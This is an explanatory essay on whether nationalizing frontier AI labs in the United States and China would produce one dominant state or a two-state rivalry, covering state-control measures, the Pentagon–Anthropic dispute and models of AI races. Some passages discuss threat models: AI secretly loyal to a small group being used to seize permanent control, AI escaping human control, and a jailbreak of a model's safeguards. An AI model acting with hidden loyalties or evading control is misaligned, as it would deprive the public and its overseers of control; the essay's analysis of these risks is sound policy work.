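# Does Nationalizing AI Lead to One Dominant State or to a Two-State Rivalry?

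## What does it mean to nationalize AI, and how close are the United States and China to it?

Nationalizing AI means that a government takes decisive control of the most advanced AI development in its country, either by owning the companies that do it or by using other legal powers over them. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has done this. Private companies build most of the strongest systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others, in China. These companies compete with domestic rivals as well as with those in the other country.

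If the US government put American companies' chips, staff and research into a single program, and the Chinese government then did the same with its own companies, a contest among seven or more companies would become a contest between two states. The same US decision could instead lead to one dominant state if China moved too late, or moved in time and still fell behind, and the American program drew so far ahead that nobody could catch it. Which outcome is more likely depends on several separate steps, and arguments about nationalization tend to skip one or two of them.

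### The vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models of its time. It needs researchers and compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a government worried about AI soon asks where the weights are stored and who guards them.

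In international relations, unipolarity means that one country is so much more powerful than any rival that none can counterbalance it. Bipolarity means that two countries are far stronger than all others and neither can dominate the other, as with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now refers to a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to abilities far beyond it, and published guesses range from days to decades. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. A six-month lead may matter little if AI improves slowly, but a great deal if an intelligence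 explosion happens within those six months. A decisive strategic advantage, a term popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. The world can be unipolar without any state having such an advantage. In the 1990s, for example, the United States had no equal but still could not run the world as it pleased.

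### Ownership, control and merger

"Nationalization" can mean three things, each of which can happen without the others. State ownership means that the government holds some or all of a lab's shares. State control means that officials can decide what the lab builds, releases or sells, regardless of who owns it. Consolidation means combining the compute, staff and research of several labs into one effort.

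Each of the three can occur without the others. Google chose to merge its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 as an ordinary business decision. The Soviet Union owned all its aircraft design bureaus but still made Mikoyan, Sukhoi and Tupolev compete for orders. The Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but Intel's managers continued to run the company. A state can likewise control five AI labs but leave them separate, each with its own chips and secrets. A country has a national project of the kind suggested by the Manhattan Project comparison only when one government controls a single merged effort.

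The distinction matters because different arguments for nationalization require different measures. Pooling scarce chips requires merging the labs, or at least their data centers. Control over security may be enough to keep model weights out of foreign hands, and giving the public a share of the profits requires only ownership. A foreign government may react to any of the three, since it can be hard to tell from outside which one has happened.

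Writers also disagree about what "soft" nationalization means. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review essay that covers events of June 2026, uses it to mean growing state control over the access, release and use of models while the labs stay privately owned. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing and "hard" for outright government ownership. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI but had no say over its releases would have gone some way toward nationalizing it by Thierer's definition, but would have hardly begun by the Cairo Review's. The Cairo Review's definition is more useful for questions about power between states, because a share of a lab's profits does not give a government's military access to its models.

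### A ladder of state control

According to the Cairo Review, the United States will probably move toward nationalizing AI in stages, and a sudden takeover is the least likely path. The same stages can be used to gauge how close both the United States and China are to nationalization.

| Rung | What the government can do | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Require reports on large training runs and clusters of chips, test models, learn of incidents | Every decision about what to build and sell |
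| Conditional permission | Hold back a release, limit who may use a model, set terms for guarding its weights | Research, hiring and the choice of what to build |
| Operational integration | Direct work for the military and intelligence agencies, steer chips and power to chosen uses, keep selected models in secure sites | Ownership, and whatever business the state has left alone |
| Seizure | Take over the lab, its weights and its data centers | A claim to compensation |

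The ladder deliberately leaves out mergers because mergers and government ownership can happen separately. A government on the third rung could force labs to merge by sending all new chips to one site, without buying any shares. It could also seize one troublesome lab and leave its rivals in business.

### The United States

The best-known American proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel Congress created to monitor the security side of US dealings with China. In November 2024, the commission put a "Manhattan Project-like program" at the top of its annual recommendations. The goal was to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. Despite its name, the program would have been a large government effort carried out through private firms. The commission recommended multiyear contracts and funding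 for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a high priority for AI supplies under defense procurement rules. It did not call for the government to seize or merge companies.

The United States adopted the lightest form of government control over AI and then partly retreated from it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large compute clusters with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, testing has relied on voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. According to The Cairo Review, Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in that arrangement, although the department removed the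 page announcing this soon after posting it.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a test of who controls a frontier model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

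On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and anyone working with the department. He warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to serve without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as a supplier the country cannot do without. Only the second belongs on the third rung of the ladder. Hegseth did not carry it out, so the courts in this dispute have not had to decide whether the Act allows such compulsion.

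On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. That evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Hegseth had told Anthropic three days earlier that he had many other vendors. Having several labs gives a government an advantage because it can discipline one by buying from another. A government that had merged them all would need some other way to get its orders obeyed.

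The court record shows that Anthropic's two restrictions were only written terms. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. So the government already had Claude working in its own secure systems, and it wanted the right to set the terms. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, thought the designation so broad that she could read it only as an attempt to destroy the company. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

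Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts have disagreed ever since. In California, Judge Rita Lin first issued a preliminary injunction and then, on August 27, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it due process, and had misread the procurement law it relied on. The talk of the Defense Production Act counted against the government, because calling a firm essential is inconsistent with sincerely fearing that it will sabotage its own product. Lin rejected one claim, finding that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked any authority to order agencies to stop using its products.

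Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the open contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's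 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

MeriTalk reported in April that, as a result of the early split, Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude as long as they kept it out of their Pentagon work. The later rulings are split in the same way. Neither court was ruling on a seizure, and even Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic by lawful means. But the appellate ruling lets the government treat a supplier's refusal as a security risk, which gives it strong leverage, short of compulsion, over any company that sells to the military.

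#### The June order and the Fable 5 shutdown

Two events in June 2026 bear on the second rung, in opposite directions. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyber operations and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as August 1 and notes a role for the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. Developers of covered models may then offer the government early access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft, which the White House shelved in May, allowed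 up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Early government access under Trump's AI order is voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Cairo Review describes the result as state access without formal state control, but adds that several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access anyway.

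Ten days later the government stopped a model that was already on sale. On June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic believed the reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that uncovered minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its side. According to the Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business alerted officials, but the details are still classified or in dispute.

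The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic first agreed to a set of security commitments, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. This episode matters more than the executive order for placing the United States on the ladder. Officials used an export law to cut customers off from a frontier model within a day, then restored access in exchange for conditions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that no statute set out a transparent process for doing so. The United States has therefore improvised something close to a power over model releases.

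#### Shares and bills

Public ownership was also being discussed at the time, for other reasons. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reports that the White House had discussed the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate equity to the government, and a fund would pass some of the profits on to American households. On June 5, Trump spoke of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said the two of them were not that far apart on economics. The size of any stake was unclear. A passive fund of this kind would give the government ownership but very little control. A half share with voting rights could give it a great deal of both, though OpenAI and Anthropic would remain separate companies.

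A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review takes this as an early sign of contingency planning. That seems about right, because although a phrase in a draft is a small step, it puts seizure among the options that legislators may discuss in public.

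On these facts, the United States is on the second rung in practice, though no statute keeps it there, and partly on the third. Frontier models run in classified settings, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China, again according to The Cairo Review. The last rung, a takeover, is much further off. It would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust that no agency could settle quickly, and the labs are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that the government does not want to run. A president would also need statutory authority to seize a lab, because in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War on the grounds that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him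 the power.

The essay names four triggers that might overcome these obstacles. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold, for example in biological engineering or in doing AI research by itself. Officials might learn too late of a major training run. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models so much that they demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. Or a Chinese breakthrough might frighten Washington. The first has partly happened, since Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic conceded a good part of the case for state control when it called its own product too dangerous to sell freely.

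### China

The Cairo Review finds that the Chinese government has the power to take over its AI labs, and that because it has this power, it seldom needs to take them over outright. The essay calls the Chinese approach "steering." It considers the assumption of many in Washington, that the government could take over the labs overnight, partly true but mostly misleading.

The Chinese state can steer AI labs through things they need to do business. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file its model with the regulator, so officials see models before the public does and can withhold approval. Labs also need chips, which US export controls have made scarce. The state is building large compute platforms and can choose who uses them. Many of the largest customers are ministries and state-owned enterprises, whose purchasing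 rules can favor one design or supplier over another. The party also has its own channels into companies, and officials use "administrative guidance" to tell a firm what they would like without issuing a formal order. Because the state can reward or refuse a lab at each of these points, owning its shares as well would add little control.

China's newest plans extend this system without merging the labs. The state body that supervises the central state-owned enterprises is pressing them to invest in compute and support open-source work. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchases of computing services, model evaluation, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. National dispatch could matter a good deal because it could let the government concentrate compute on one lab in a crisis. The government would then have much of a national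 project without nationalizing anything.

Official policy also gives reasons for stopping there. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirms the place of private firms in the Chinese economy, and the "AI Plus" program aims to spread AI through industry and services, which calls for many suppliers. Frontier work depends on engineers who can leave and on open exchange with other researchers. The Cairo Review argues that a seized lab could lose its best people and fall behind even if it had first claim on the state's chips. However, I think the planning documents are better evidence of what the party wants than of what happens to a company that is slow to comply.

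In military work, the two countries differ most from what an outsider might expect. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have worked deeply with the country's defense industry, whereas American labs openly serve the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. China's system is so closed that a lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that such work isn't happening. Still, on the public record, American labs rank higher on the third rung in military work, while Chinese labs rank higher on the first two rungs in everything else. The essay concludes that China is further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to routinely steering its labs.

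It lists five conditions under which the Chinese government might go further:

- a lab becomes indispensable and resists guidance
- a model causes a serious security or political incident
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, most likely over Taiwan
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's
- leading labs slip out of reach by using foreign data centers or foreign capital

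Even then, according to the essay, tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions would probably come before expropriation. The fourth condition mirrors the American fear of a Chinese breakthrough, so success by either country would give the other's government a reason to act.

### Who wants nationalization

The loudest recent calls to nationalize AI in the United States come from the left and have little to do with beating China. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the public to expropriate the AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should take them over and run their models for the public good. The 2024 commission wanted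 a race with China, but its proposal left the companies private. A government could therefore satisfy those who want public ownership without satisfying those who want a national effort against China, or the reverse.

Opponents divide in a similar way. Thierer objects on economic grounds. He argues that markets find out by trial which ideas work, whereas officials who co-own AI companies would have to choose the firms and technical approaches themselves. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons is steering AI policy off course. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejects the comparison on the ground that his chips serve video games and medical imaging too, though he has an obvious interest in selling them. Thierer's argument bears directly on what a merger would do, because he wants to protect the rivalry between companies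 that supporters of a single project hope to end.

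## Would one national project end the race between labs at home?

A single national project would end most of the commercial race at home, because it would have no other domestic lab to beat. It would still face a foreign competitor, and simple models of AI races suggest that much of the danger remains even with only one rival.

### Why labs race

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Some of that pressure comes from other American labs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced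 in September that he was leaving Anthropic, blamed a race between that company and OpenAI.

In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the risk of disaster by some minimum amount, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. Impatience for profits raises the hurdle a little. It rises further because each lab ignores the losses of the other labs, which a disaster would also destroy. With three labs the hurdle is 8.3% a month, and 7.5 points of that come from the chance to win the market by arriving early. If one rule set the pace for all three, the hurdle would be 0.25%. The split partly reflects Gan's decision to set the strength of the contest for the market so that racing labs would put half their compute into research.

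Merging the labs ends the race between them at home and makes one organization bear all the losses that the separate labs had ignored. A team that needs until March to finish its safety tests no longer has to worry that a domestic competitor will release in February. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case for a national or allied project, on the grounds that companies face pressure from markets and shareholders and do not have to account for the risks they impose on everyone else.

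### Rivalry inside the project

Teams within a single project could still race each other, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). If four labs merged, four groups with their own methods would each want the next large training run, and the director could give it to only one. A team might promise quick results to get the chips, or play down a worrying test result.

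How far a national project would end the race probably depends on what its teams share. Gan finds that if separate labs published every discovery at once, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, since none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. A merged project whose teams shared every discovery would resemble that case. But a secret project may keep its teams apart for security, which would let a team build up a private lead again.

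Government agencies would also compete, though more over control than speed. The Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department already help shape American AI policy, and nationalization would give them a single project to fight over. Such rivalry has led to duplicate work before. In the 1950s, the US Army developed the Jupiter intermediate-range missile while the Air Force developed a competing one, Thor.

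A national project could deliberately preserve competition between companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it might let many firms fine-tune its models (adapt them with further training) and compete to sell access to them. Those firms could not train a frontier model themselves, but they would still want the newest one as early as possible, and their customers and lobbyists would help them push for it.

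### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, predates all the current labs except DeepMind. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

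A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on ability rather than on cutting corners.

In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s × e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/µ. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster is ε/*n*, because the team's cut matters only if it wins, and all *n* teams are equally likely to win. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). Doubling the number of teams therefore halves safety, unless µ is so high that every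 team still chooses full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own ability (the private case) and for teams that know everyone's (the public case). In the private case, weak teams take the fewest safety precautions. In the public case, the strongest team always wins, and how safely it acts depends on its lead over the runner-up. For low µ, the chance of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/((*n*+1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) in the private case and 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)) in the public case.

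Now suppose that four American labs and one Chinese lab are racing, and the American labs merge. The number of teams falls from five to two. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | µ = 1: five teams → two | µ = 2: five teams → two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | µ/(*en*) | 80% → 50% | 60% → 0% |
| Their own ability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 83% → 67% | 67% → 33% |
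| Everyone's ability | Margin over the runner-up, divided by *e* | 83% → 67% | 67% → 42% |

Merging lowers the risk in every row. But when corner-cutting matters a lot (µ = 1), most of the risk remains after the merger. A team with no rival would win whatever it did, so it would choose full safety and the risk would drop to zero. In the µ = 1 column, removing the last competitor therefore reduces the risk more than removing the previous three.

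The table also overstates the merger's benefit, because it holds enmity fixed. Washington may fear losing to Beijing more than American labs fear losing to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026, saying that China would not join it and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reports. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their model cannot mix friendly and hostile rivals, but it does allow a rough comparison. With µ = 1 and public knowledge, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 67% chance of disaster. Two teams with the same enmity face a 42% chance, but raising their enmity to 1 brings it back to 67%. The merger's whole benefit can therefore disappear if it replaces a commercial race with a more hostile national one.

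Merging teams can also make the race more dangerous. This happens when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak and reckless team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 1.3% to 3%. The risk is small either way, and Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge.

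#### What the model leaves out

Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and cannot pause or respond to what a rival does. Merging also doesn't raise a team's ability, because the merged project's ability is drawn at random like any other team's. If pooling the labs' resources gave the project a longer lead, it could take more precautions than the table implies. The model also assumes that disasters happen only because teams choose to take risks, which is why a lone team's risk is zero. A real project without competitors could still cause a disaster through ignorance or overconfidence.

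Rival firms that can respond to each other may slow down without a merger or a government order. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI moves ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

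The two models give opposite results on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, because a leader that sees a close rival takes less care over safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their model seems better suited to a race that lasts for years, in which each side sees the other's releases and adjusts. They add that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a merger that made American research secret could end the race between American labs but make restraint between the two countries less likely.

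In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that the number of firms matters. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Consolidation helps in some versions of the model but not in all.

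In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the way the risk changes with the number of labs is more informative than the exact percentages. Gan models a domestic industry, but if the second lab represents a foreign project, the result resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues, with consolidation lowering the risk but leaving much of it.

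### Slowing several labs without merging them

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends on what would happen without one. Hadshar and Davidson argue that rival labs might not race recklessly, because they have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also gain by selling safer products if customers want safety and can recognize it. The Civitas Institute is hopeful that customers will be able to recognize it, because outside researchers share more about how models behave and California's SB 53 makes labs disclose some safety information. Competition can even slow a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may hold back so that a rival's experience reveals the risks first, although they rush to release when moving first brings a strong advantage.

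Hadshar and Davidson also think that regulation could restrain several labs at once. Gan's results suggest that it could, if it controls the pace of research. A rule that sets the pace for all three labs cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, with the labs still separate. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, only cuts the chance to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, the chance is 57%.

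American policy so far resembles the weaker options. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Labs that tried to agree among themselves to slow down might break competition law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the companies fear this. It is also unclear whether the labs want binding rules. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

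The government does have power over separate labs, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. But in that case officials stopped the use of a finished model. To enforce a rule on the pace of research, they would have to monitor work that customers never see.

### Concentration of power

In an analysis updated in March 2025, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing Western AGI development would probably be "net bad", and they say no one should be confident that it would be net good. Their main objection is that one project would hold too much power. They also think a merger would do little to reduce the danger of AI escaping human control, partly because China would probably speed up in response.

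Several labs employ people who understand frontier AI well enough to expose wrongdoing at other labs and who have a motive to do so. A single project would remove those outside experts. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, so it could keep them to itself, and outsiders would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the president. Hadshar and Davidson argue that these conditions would make it easier for a small group to build AI that is secretly loyal to them and use it to seize permanent control.

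The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of having separate labs. Anthropic could take the government to court, which the managers of a state-run project could hardly do, but the Pentagon turned to OpenAI instead.

A careful design could reduce the danger. The project could train and test models but leave selling them to private companies, and the law could bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. A monopoly has no competitors to lose customers to, so only policy would require it to keep serving them, and it might become strong enough to change that policy.

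They list the main ways in which they could be wrong:

- only a single project might be secure enough against theft
- regulators might fail to restrain a race between separate labs
- China might speed up less than the United States, which would widen the American lead and ease the race
- someone might find reliable ways to make a single project share its services and to prevent a coup
- loss of control over AI, or the spread of catastrophic weapons, might be a greater danger than concentrated power
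- a good version of a single project might become achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be poor
- centralization might be closer to inevitable than they think

People probably disagree most about how the dangers compare. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and note that many others put it higher. Someone who starts from the 75% in Gan's example could reasonably accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a safer race. The September accord also makes Hadshar and Davidson's worry about regulation look more serious than it did in 2024, since the companies accepted audits without changing their pace.

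### Stopping work inside one project

The strongest practical argument for a merger is that one body can stop work more easily than several can. Labs have published thresholds at which they promise to pause, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A single project could set one list of thresholds, with no domestic rival to ignore them. Pausing would not require an agreement between companies or an exemption from competition law, and one order could halt every large training run in the country.

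Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a project might use this advantage, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected serious danger, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it halted. The president could also order a stop, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over safety. One team would estimate the risks, and other people would decide what to do about them.

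The board would rule on each major model before training, after the first and largest stage of training, before any use inside the project, and before the model gained new permissions. At each point the technical teams would have to show that going ahead was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make such a case for much more advanced systems, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

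The project would still have reasons to avoid pausing. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organizations to favor people who give reassuring assessments, and warns that when tests are inconclusive, fear of a foreign adversary could persuade the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. The proposal therefore requires a supermajority of the board to let work continue, so work would stop if the board were divided.

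## Would pooling a country's AI resources widen its lead abroad?

Merging the American labs would probably widen the US lead over China by some months. Most of that gain would come at the start, and a badly run merger could cancel it out. The size of the gain depends on how much extra compute improves the models, which is harder to measure than the present lead.

### The gap between the best models

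The most recent measurement puts China about three months behind the United States. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Progress Index, a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The comparison leaves out Chinese models with closed weights and unreleased models from either country.

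US government testers have found longer gaps. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, as about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber operations, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

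Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a test can hardly distinguish between models that all score above 90%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

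Percentages can also mislead, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. In Raschka's comparison, however, the 93 days correspond to a difference of about 8%.

The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Different measurements for 2026 put the gap at roughly three to eight months. The lead could also grow without a merger. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a possible gap of up to nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

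### The gap in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI traces chips through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's findings (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

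Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, used the heat those units can remove to work out how much power the servers could draw, and then calculated how many chips the buildings could hold. They estimated a capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, yet SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

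China cannot easily make up the difference at home. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each chip is less powerful.

### What a merged project would gain

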